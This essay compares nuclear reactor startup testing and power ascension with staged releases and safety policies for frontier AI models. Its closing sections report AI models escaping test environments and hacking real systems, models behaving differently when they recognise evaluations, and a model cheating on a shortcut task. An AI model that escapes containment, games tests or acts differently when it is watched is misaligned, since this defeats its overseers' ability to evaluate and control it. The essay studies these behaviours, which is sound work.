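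Natural circulation tests matter as much in these reactors as in water-cooled ones, but they can start from much higher power. At the Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State, which produced 400 megawatts of heat, the startup team tripped the reactor and its pumps from higher and higher power levels, reaching full power in 1981. Each time, they checked that the sodium kept flowing and removed the decay heat.

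Engineers at EBR-II, a smaller sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, went further in April 1986. They switched off the main pumps at full power and prevented the control rods from dropping. The core heated up and expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction faded, with no damage to the fuel. The reactor had been running for more than 20 years, and the engineers knew its behavior well enough to predict the result. A team starting up a new design would not have that experience.

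The NRC's advice to monitor vibration at every power level also applies to sodium-cooled reactors. In December 1995, 20 months after first criticality, Japan's Monju plant was at about 40 percent power when the tube around a thermometer broke off inside a sodium pipe. The flowing sodium had made the tube vibrate until the metal cracked. Several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked out and burned. It came from a secondary circuit and was not significantly radioactive, but the plant did not restart until 2010. In a water-cooled plant, a broken thermometer tube would more likely have caused a short shutdown.

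In some molten salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the salt and flows around the circuit. The fission products that emit delayed neutrons flow with it, and some of them decay outside the core, where their neutrons do not help sustain the chain reaction. The startup team therefore needs to measure how much the multiplication factor k changes when the pump runs.

At the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment in Tennessee, which first went critical in 1965, physicists compared the control rod positions that kept the reactor critical with the fuel pump running and with it stopped. Circulating the fuel lowered k by about 0.21 percent, which meant that roughly a third of the delayed neutrons were lost from the core. With fewer delayed neutrons, a given excess in k makes power rise faster. If the pump fails, the delayed neutrons return to the core and raise k, which operators of water reactors would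 not expect.

### Using a prototype as the test

Section 50.43(e) of the NRC's regulations requires a company seeking approval for a novel design to show that the design's safety features work, using analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination of these. The company may instead test a prototype plant over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions. The NRC may then impose extra requirements for the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect people during the tests.

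The second option makes the startup program part of the evidence for the license. It suits designs whose safety depends on how the whole plant behaves, such as how heat spreads slowly from the core to the ground. A test rig can reproduce one pipe or tank but may not reproduce the behavior of the whole plant.

### China's loss-of-cooling tests

The best recent example of such a test comes from HTR-PM, a plant in Shandong province, China, where two helium-cooled reactors share one 210-megawatt turbine. Each reactor can produce 250 megawatts of heat and holds about 420,000 fuel balls, each 6 centimeters wide. Fresh balls go in at the top while the reactor runs, and used ones come out at the bottom.

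| Date | Step at HTR-PM |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2021 | First reactor critical |
| November 11, 2021 | Second reactor critical |
| December 20, 2021 | Connected to the grid |
| December 9, 2022 | Both reactors at 200 megawatts of heat |
| August 13 and September 1, 2023 | Loss-of-cooling tests, one on each reactor |
| December 6, 2023 | Commercial operation |

HTR-PM took 815 days from first criticality to commercial operation, compared with 147 days at Vogtle 3. It was the first plant of its kind, while Vogtle's builders had four earlier AP1000s to learn from.

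Researchers from Tsinghua University, which developed the design, described the two tests in the journal *Joule* in 2024. Each reactor was running at 200 megawatts when the team stopped its normal cooling. They used no emergency core cooling or other cooling system that needed power. Heat from the fuel spread through the graphite around it to the steel vessel and then to the surroundings. Thermometers in the reactor's structures showed that temperatures stabilized within about 35 hours.

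This works because the core produces only about 3 megawatts per cubic meter, around a thirtieth as much as a large water-cooled core, and is tall and narrow, about 11 meters by 3, so heat never has far to travel to the wall. The drawback is that the vessel is very large for the power it supplies.

The tests are strong evidence because they used complete reactors at commercial scale, but they leave some questions to calculation. Both were run at 80 percent of design power, and a reactor at the full 250 megawatts would have about a quarter more decay heat to lose. No thermometer can stay fixed inside a moving bed of fuel balls, so engineers have to calculate the highest fuel temperature from readings around the bed. Cooling would also be harder if a broken pipe let the helium escape, because helium under pressure helps spread the heat.

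### The race to July 4

In the United States, several companies are testing much smaller reactors first. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, directing the Department of Energy to speed up approval of test reactors, with the goal of having at least three reach criticality by July 4, 2026. In August 2025, the Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies for its Reactor Pilot Program. It opened a successor program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, in March 2026.

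The Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorizes these reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026), a company first agrees with the Department on the design requirements and the approach to safety analysis, then submits a preliminary and a final safety analysis, and then undergoes a readiness review. According to Dalton's *Oklo Gets Green Light For Startup Of Texas Isotope Test Reactor* (2026), the review of Oklo's Groves reactor covered the facility, procedures, staff training and safety management. Oklo could load fuel only after this review.

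Four reactors met the deadline, and Groves followed a month later.

| Reactor and company | Coolant | Critical in 2026 | Highest power reported | Next planned step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares | Sodium in heat pipes | June 4 | Zero power | Another demonstration reactor and first electricity in 2027 |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | Helium | June 18 | About 10 kW of electricity | A more powerful reactor |
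| Unity, Deployable Energy | Helium, with water to slow the neutrons | June 30 | Zero power | Commercial reactors by 2028 |
| Critical Test Reactor, Aalo Atomics | Sodium planned, none in this test | July 4 | Zero power | A sodium plant without fuel, then a 10-megawatt reactor |
| Groves, Oklo | Water | August 5 | Limited to 100 watts | Finish operating by the end of 2026; use the experience for isotope production |

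**Mark-0** tested the core physics of a reactor that will use heat pipes, sealed tubes in which sodium evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. Antares wants to supply electricity to US military sites by the end of September 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). American Nuclear Society's *Aalo and Antares progress on Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) described the 2027 reactor as a separate machine, so Antares has yet to run heat pipes that carry a core's full heat.

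**Unity** was part of the Launch Pad, not the Pilot Program, but the Department of Energy (2026) counted it as the third reactor toward the president's goal. Its crew raised k in small steps, measuring the response and returning the core to a safely subcritical state before the next step. Power Magazine's *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026) reported that the project took about 150 days to go from kickoff to a reactor ready for criticality. More than 100 Idaho National Laboratory staff helped, and the test used an existing shielded room at the lab.

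**Aalo's reactor** went critical at 12:20 a.m. on July 4, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*. Aalo-X is the name of the later power reactor, although the Department of Energy (2026) used it for this one. The reactor that went critical has a full-scale core with no sodium in it. Aalo is testing the sodium equipment separately, in a plant without nuclear fuel, so an accident there would not involve a radioactive core. However, sodium absorbs and scatters some neutrons, so the company will have to repeat or correct its physics measurements once the core is full of it. Aalo-X will be the first test of how the hot sodium and the core affect each other.

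Groves is a water-filled pool reactor, so it provides no experience with other coolants. It is meant to give Oklo practice at building and running a reactor. The Department of Energy's *CX-271014*, an environmental document, gives its power limit as 100 watts. Oklo's sodium-cooled power plant, Aurora, is a separate project.

### How far Ward 250 has gone

Valar Atomics is the only one of the five companies known to have raised its reactor's power significantly. To prepare, it ran a full-scale prototype without nuclear fuel through five months of heat and pressure tests. In November 2025 it tested a core at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where physicists studied 10 critical arrangements of the fuel and ran 26 subcritical tests in a week, according to Power Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). The company then built Ward 250 in Utah with its cooling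 and power equipment already in place.

Molinelli (2026) reported in *Race against the clock for US Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* that the reactor was producing 10 kilowatts of heat four days after criticality. The first target was 100 kilowatts, and the planned peak was 250. On July 1, Valar used the reactor's electricity to run a small Nvidia computer in front of an audience.

Reports conflict on the power level that day. Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage* gave 37 percent of full power, which would be 37 kilowatts of heat if full power means the first target, or about 93 if it means the peak. Deseret News (2026) reported 100 kilowatts of electricity but probably confused electricity with heat, because Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) put the electricity at around 10 kilowatts. That article, from late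 September, mentioned no higher output.

Even 93 kilowatts is tiny for a power reactor. An hour after a trip that ended a long run at 250 kilowatts, Ward 250 would produce about 2.5 kilowatts of decay heat, roughly what an electric kettle uses. An AP1000 would produce about 34 megawatts.

The small size makes an early test much safer but the result less useful for a larger reactor. A core twice as large in every dimension, with the same power per cubic meter, produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to lose it through. Valar eventually wants a five-megawatt version, at least 20 times as powerful as the present reactor's peak. Successful passive cooling at 250 kilowatts would not show that the larger version could cool itself. The Chinese tests at 200 megawatts are more informative about larger reactors, but only those with a similar shape and power density.

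### The dispute over speed

Supporters of the program argue that companies learn more by building a small reactor than by spending years analyzing a large one. Valar's chief executive, Isaiah Taylor, said in a video interview posted on Dailymotion that the company likes "to move quickly in small steps". A mistake in a 100-kilowatt reactor is cheaper and less dangerous than the same mistake in a power station, and engineers can use real measurements to correct their models before anyone designs the next version. Antares' chief executive, Jordan Bramble, credited the program with improving the company's grasp of regulation and its supply chain.

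This applies the logic of power ascension to a series of reactors, and it is a good argument as long as each reactor is small enough that a failure would do little harm.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argued in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that fixed deadlines and lighter review weaken the assurance that a reactor is safe. Much of the political pressure for speed comes from the demand for electricity to run AI data centers. A reviewer who finds a gap in a safety analysis a week before a presidential deadline has a strong incentive to accept a promise to fix it later.

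The Department of Energy's conflicting roles make this worse. It had to meet the president's target, it publicly promoted the companies, and it decided whether their reactors were ready. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The NRC observed the authorization of Unity, which gives some outside scrutiny, but as an observer it could not refuse permission.

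The target also gave companies a reason to run the easiest test that would count. A reactor could meet it by going critical at zero power, with or without a working coolant. Aalo's core contained no sodium, and a company that delayed criticality until the sodium was installed would have missed the date. Valar is a counterexample. It chose to go critical with its cooling system installed, and it had said in May that its goal for July 4 was to produce power.

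The Department of Energy has also claimed too much for the results. It wrote in its Mark-0 announcement that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", but a zero-power test barely involves cooling. Valar described the test's value more accurately: "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering".

A serious release was very unlikely at zero power, so none of this means the reactors were unsafe to test. The critics' case becomes stronger at the next stage, when companies raise power or cite these tests when asking to sell reactors.

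### What the NRC requires now

All of these companies need a license from the NRC to operate commercially. No NRC rule lists the startup tests that a gas, sodium or molten-salt reactor must pass, but the general requirements for a test program, including Criterion XI, apply to every type. The applicant proposes the tests, power levels and hold points, and NRC staff judge whether they are enough. In 2024 guidance on advanced reactors, the staff ask applicants to describe their inspections and tests from manufacturing to startup.

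Part 53 is a newer set of licensing rules for reactors of any technology. The version the NRC proposed in October 2024 keeps the choice of evidence offered by section 50.43(e) and leaves the applicant to determine which startup tests its design requires. That is sensible for designs as different as Ward 250 and a molten-salt reactor, but it makes the reviewers' job harder, because they have no standard list to compare with the applicant's.

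The NRC has also changed where some startup tests can take place. In June 2025 its commissioners decided that loading fuel into a microreactor at a factory does not count as operating it if the reactor has features that prevent a chain reaction. They also allowed factories to test microreactors under the rules for non-power reactors. A manufacturer could then find a bad control rod before shipping the reactor. Tests for shipping damage and connection mistakes would still have to happen at the destination.

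The agency has proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for rapidly deploying many similar microreactors. Deployable Energy may use these rules, and expects to submit its results from Unity in future license applications. If the reactors are identical, this could work much like first-plant-only testing. But Unity's zero-power test cannot replace a test of the helium cooling.

The most important question is therefore how much the NRC may rely on the Department of Energy's tests. Executive Order 14300, signed on the same day as the order on test reactors, required the NRC to create a faster route to approval for designs that the Department or the military had tested and shown to work safely. The NRC's reviewers are to focus on risks from the new commercial use and not reopen those that the Department or the military has already addressed. For Mark-0, the Department has measured how the core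 behaves at zero power, and the NRC could reasonably use those measurements. The Department has not yet tested how the heat pipes carry away full power or what happens when some of them fail. If the NRC treated those risks as settled too, they would first be tested in customers' reactors.

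## How AI systems are released in stages today

AI developers also use staged releases for some of their systems, adding users, functions or larger versions of the model step by step and using each step to find problems. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. Models with more parameters tend to write more coherently. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and worried that people might use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released the smallest first and the largest nine months later, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts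 of Language Models*.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | First announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for building detectors |
| August | 774 million | First version of its report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and the code of a detector |

### What OpenAI looked for between steps

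OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no evidence that anyone was doing it. The discussion had died down by the May release, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. This kind of monitoring works best for detecting amateurs, because governments and organized criminals rarely plan in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

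Four outside research groups studied GPT-2 under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories, hand-picking the most readable ones from each model. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time, compared with around 75 percent for the two larger models, which was about the same as for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so by this measure, releasing the largest model added less risk than the release before it.

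OpenAI also tested whether software could recognize the model's writing. A simple detector was right 88 percent of the time with text from the smallest version but only 74 percent with text from the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A better detector reached about 95 percent on the largest.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because half the test samples came from the model. If a language model wrote 100 of a website's 10,000 posts, and the detector misclassified 5 percent of each kind, it would catch 95 of the model's posts but also flag 495 written by people.

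Delaying release became less useful as others caught up. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, and OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could reproduce its work regardless of what it decided. For the last two releases, OpenAI considered the lack of visible misuse and the benefits people had already found, such as completing code and correcting grammar. OpenAI made this general judgment alone, without setting an acceptance criterion in advance.

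### What a developer can increase

Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it. Developers of the most capable models now usually keep the weights on their own computers and let users send requests over the internet, so they can adjust more than the model's size.

| Quantity | Narrow start | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A few vetted organizations | Anyone who signs up |
| Functions | Text answers only | Searching the web, running code, fine-tuning |
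| Autonomy | A person approves each action | The system works alone for hours |
| Permitted fields | No help with hacking or dangerous biology | Help in these fields for verified specialists |
| Weights | Only on the developer's computers | Free for anyone to download |
| Use inside the company | A small test team | All staff, including those building the next model |

A developer can adjust each of these separately. For example, it could let millions of people chat with a model while letting only 50 companies use it as an agent that acts on their computers.

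Adding a function such as fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, can undermine earlier test results. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models wrote text consistent with each ideology, and an existing detector recognized little of it as machine-written. A developer that had tested only the original model would not have known this.

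Releasing the weights is the hardest step to reverse, because the developer cannot recall copies or see what people do with them. Weights can also leak before a planned release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers and planned to release the weights afterward. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked them 12 days later. The paper found no standard length for the stages of a release, but noted that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

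Companies use a new model internally before any public release, and this use can already be risky. In the summer of 2026, models from several developers escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A company can therefore limit which employees use a new model and what the model can access, as it would with customers.

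### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has released its most capable systems in stages, mainly by limiting who can use them and in which fields. In April 2026 it gave about 150 organizations a preview of a model called Claude Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic had judged that existing safeguards were not good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

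The public model, Claude Fable 5, came out on June 9 with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a Fable user asked about certain risky topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

Anthropic deliberately made these safeguards too strict at first, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. A biology student asking how a virus enters a cell might have received an answer from the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company later changed the biology safeguards to reduce such mistakes substantially. Loosening safeguards over time is a form of staged release, since each change lets users ask the stronger model about more subjects.

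Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards removed. At first, only a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure could use it. They got access through Project Glasswing, a program in which Anthropic worked with the US government.

Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again describes a single model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programs. For instance, a company that tests banks' computer defenses could apply to use Mythos for that work, while its accountants use Fable.

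### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Many developers also have a safety policy that covers all their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Nine of the 12 policies used capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. The developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold if the safeguards are good enough, so crossing one is not the same as failing a test. Nine policies set conditions for stopping deployment if the safeguards are not good enough, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

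As of December 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds. If a model reached the High threshold, OpenAI had to reduce the risk sufficiently before deploying it. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needed safeguards during development, even if it never planned to release the model.

In biology, a model was rated High if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, several small improvements could each look harmless but together make a weapon much easier to build. A model was rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to the right equipment.

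Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, its staff identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Separate groups of levels covered misuse by people, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

Both companies had to find out whether a model had reached a threshold, which is difficult because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. A model might fail a hacking task with one attempt and no tools, but succeed with ten attempts and a program for searching code. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, therefore committed to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. The policies typically called for tests during training and before and after deployment.

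### How Anthropic's thresholds have changed

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and revises it often. Three versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also covers a review that takes place before the company uses a model internally.

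The threshold for AI research concerns whether AI is doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two statements Anthropic made about this threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is going. But they show that a developer can cross a threshold on a forecast alone, before any model has passed or failed a test.

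METR listed Anthropic among the companies with conditions for stopping, but critics pointed out that in February 2026 the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web. Anthropic now holds models back largely at its own discretion.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays on November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The delays apply to different stages of a model's life.

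Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, while it waits for better misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. Amodei wrote that the existing classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has delayed some launches. CyberScoop reported that the pause was six weeks long, but Amodei set that period for a separate delay in training.

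**Internal use.** The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The company wanted time to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, which is how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no security incident had prompted the delay. He said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

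As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. Without the wait, a new model could be used to help build its successor on the day it was finished, before anyone had used it much.

How much the wait matters depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company finishes one every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, researchers would have the newest model for 46 of every 60 days. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, these researchers would never use the newest model, because the company would always finish a better one before the wait ended.

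In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that keeping the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. In the group's model, the pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a forecast of how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

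### Who decides and who can check

The table compares the arrangements. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it describes the policies of December 2025.

| Arrangement | What increases | Evidence required | Who decides | Does a failure stop expansion? | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Size of the public model | Signs of misuse, detection tests, partner studies | OpenAI | Misuse could delay the next size, but there was no fixed criterion | Four research partners; anyone after release |
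| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Users and permitted fields | Verification of the applicant | Anthropic | Unverified applicants can still use Fable 5.2 | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's release pause | Users of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Yes, while the pause lasts | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use in capabilities research | None beyond the passing of 14 days | Anthropic | The wait is a fixed period, not a test | Embedded evaluators |
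| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Deployment; also development at the Critical level | Capability tests and adequate safeguards | OpenAI | Yes, until the safeguards are sufficient | Reviewers the company chooses to involve |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Deployment and development | Capability tests and adequate safeguards | Google DeepMind | Yes, under its conditions for halting | Reviewers the company chooses to involve |

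The developer makes the final decision in every row of the table. OpenAI has a group that reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harm on which its thresholds depend, but that group is part of the company.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are outsiders with "employee-like access" to its models. They come from METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. An embedded evaluator can examine an unreleased model and ask its developers questions, whereas other outside researchers usually see only the finished product.

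Someone still has to choose the outsiders. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide which people and organizations get early access. If the developer chooses, testers may fear that publishing embarrassing results will lose them access to the next model. A board could also pick testers whose uses the developer had not thought of, such as a hospital in a country where the company has no customers.

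### What the law and the White House accord add

California's Senate Bill 53 makes part of this voluntary practice mandatory. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and they must comply with it. Developers still write their own thresholds, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with than one that commits to specific tests.

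The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a new model reaches the highest tier, the company has to define a higher one.

The main federal step in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary AI commitments from September 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may have to start by judging each company against its own rules.

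Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord called for steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. He wants Congress to require such arrangements, with "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.

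Under his proposal, the government could block a public release, internal use or even training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. An auditor hired under the accord can report a problem, but the commitments are voluntary, so the company can still go ahead.

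## Whether stepwise power ascension is a workable model for AI

A reactor's startup team mainly raises one measurable quantity, thermal power, and both the decay heat and the radioactive material in the core grow with it. An AI developer can expand deployment along at least six dimensions, from the number of users to the release of the weights, and none of them tracks harm as closely as thermal power does.

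### Several scales instead of one

If a chatbot makes random mistakes, doubling its users roughly doubles the harm. But the number of users is a poor measure of misuse risk, because one person who wants help making a virus is more dangerous than a million who want recipes. An agent that can move money may also do more damage in one session than a text-only system does in a year.

Harm is harder to define for AI than for a nuclear plant. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear risk assessment focuses on core damage that releases radioactivity. Concerns about AI include manipulation of public opinion, automated hacking and systems that escape human control. Even for weapons alone, a developer would need to know which steps of production AI makes easier, for which people and by how much. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's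 president, doubts that anyone can answer such questions well before the dangerous systems exist. He wants companies to adopt rough rules early and revise them often.

However, a developer only needs a scale for one system and the failures that matter most there, rather than one for all of AI. For a coding agent, the scale could be the number of files it can delete without approval. A scale can also use more than one quantity, as in boiling-water reactors, where hold points are defined by both power and coolant flow. The developer can raise one quantity at a time, so that engineers know which change to suspect if failures increase.

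Six quantities with three settings each give 729 possible combinations. Raising one quantity by one setting at a time, from all at their lowest to all at their highest, takes 12 steps and tests 13 combinations. That is a manageable program, but customers may later use one of the 716 untested combinations.

Staged release works best for accidents and poorly for rare, deliberate misuse, because a month without incidents among 1,000 users may only mean that none of them was a competent attacker. For biological weapons, testing what a model can do gives better evidence than counting sessions without incidents.

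### Forecasts in place of a physical model

Startup teams compare each test result with a predicted value calculated beforehand. Nobody can calculate a language model's behavior from its weights the way physicists calculate rod worth, so a developer needs another source of predictions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the closest substitute so far, deployment simulation. The researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last answer from each, and have the new model write a replacement. They count how often the new answers contain each kind of bad behavior, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, they count again in real conversations and compare the two rates.

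The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behavior in GPT-5.4 Thinking before its release, and tested the method retrospectively on earlier models. The median error across all these forecasts was a factor of 1.5. For a forecast of 10 bad answers in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. Half the forecasts were further off, and OpenAI acknowledges that the largest errors can be roughly ten times greater.

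A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 is still useful at a hold point, although an error that large would be alarming in a measurement of control rod worth. A developer that expects 10 bad answers in 100,000 and finds 60 has a good reason to stop. Without a forecast, it might accept the same result because 99.94 percent of the answers were not bad.

The method is a weaker guide to the next level of access. OpenAI traced much of the error, especially in the worst cases, to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can reduce. But it was comparing successive versions of a chatbot with broadly similar users. When a developer adds a new function or a new group of customers, people make requests that do not appear in old conversations. The forecast is therefore least reliable when the developer needs it most, just as steam pipes that are quiet at 75 percent power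 may still resonate at 93 percent. The developer could admit a few of the new customers first and use their conversations to update the forecast before admitting the rest.

OpenAI has also tried the method on agents. It used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to forecast how coding agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave. Letting the new model repeat that work on live systems could have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. The researchers gave the simulating model the code as it stood at the time of each task and a database of earlier tool responses. With this information, the simulated records were so realistic that a separate model could hardly distinguish them from real ones. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

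Outsiders can make their own, rougher forecasts from public data. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. An auditor could use such a forecast to check whether the developer's prediction was suspiciously favorable.

### Stopping and going back

A reactor trip ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still produces decay heat that must be removed. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse new requests almost as fast, but an agent may already have sent emails, changed a database or written code that other programs now use. Decay heat falls along a known curve, while faulty code can do more damage a year later than on the first day.

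Customers may also depend on the system by then. If a hospital has replaced its scheduling staff with an agent, switching the agent off causes harm of its own. The developer needs to keep the previous version ready, just as a nuclear plant needs somewhere to send its steam when the turbine stops.

A developer can't shut down every copy of a model after publishing its weights, the way an operator can trip a reactor, so publishing them is a poor choice for an intermediate step. The evidence for publishing has to cover everything people might do with the model afterward, including removing its safeguards.

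The nuclear practice carries over well to hosted systems. A startup team times the control rods before relying on them, and an AI developer can likewise cut off an agent mid-task and time how long it takes to stop. The developer can also make more of the agent's actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

### When a system recognizes the test

Unlike a steam valve, an AI model might behave differently because engineers are watching it. On December 2, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

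That number does not show how much the model's behavior changed. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring this. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

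The effect can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

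In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told that its task was part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. The rate fell to 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. This fits the OpenAI result fairly well, because the line hinted at what the benchmark measured. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

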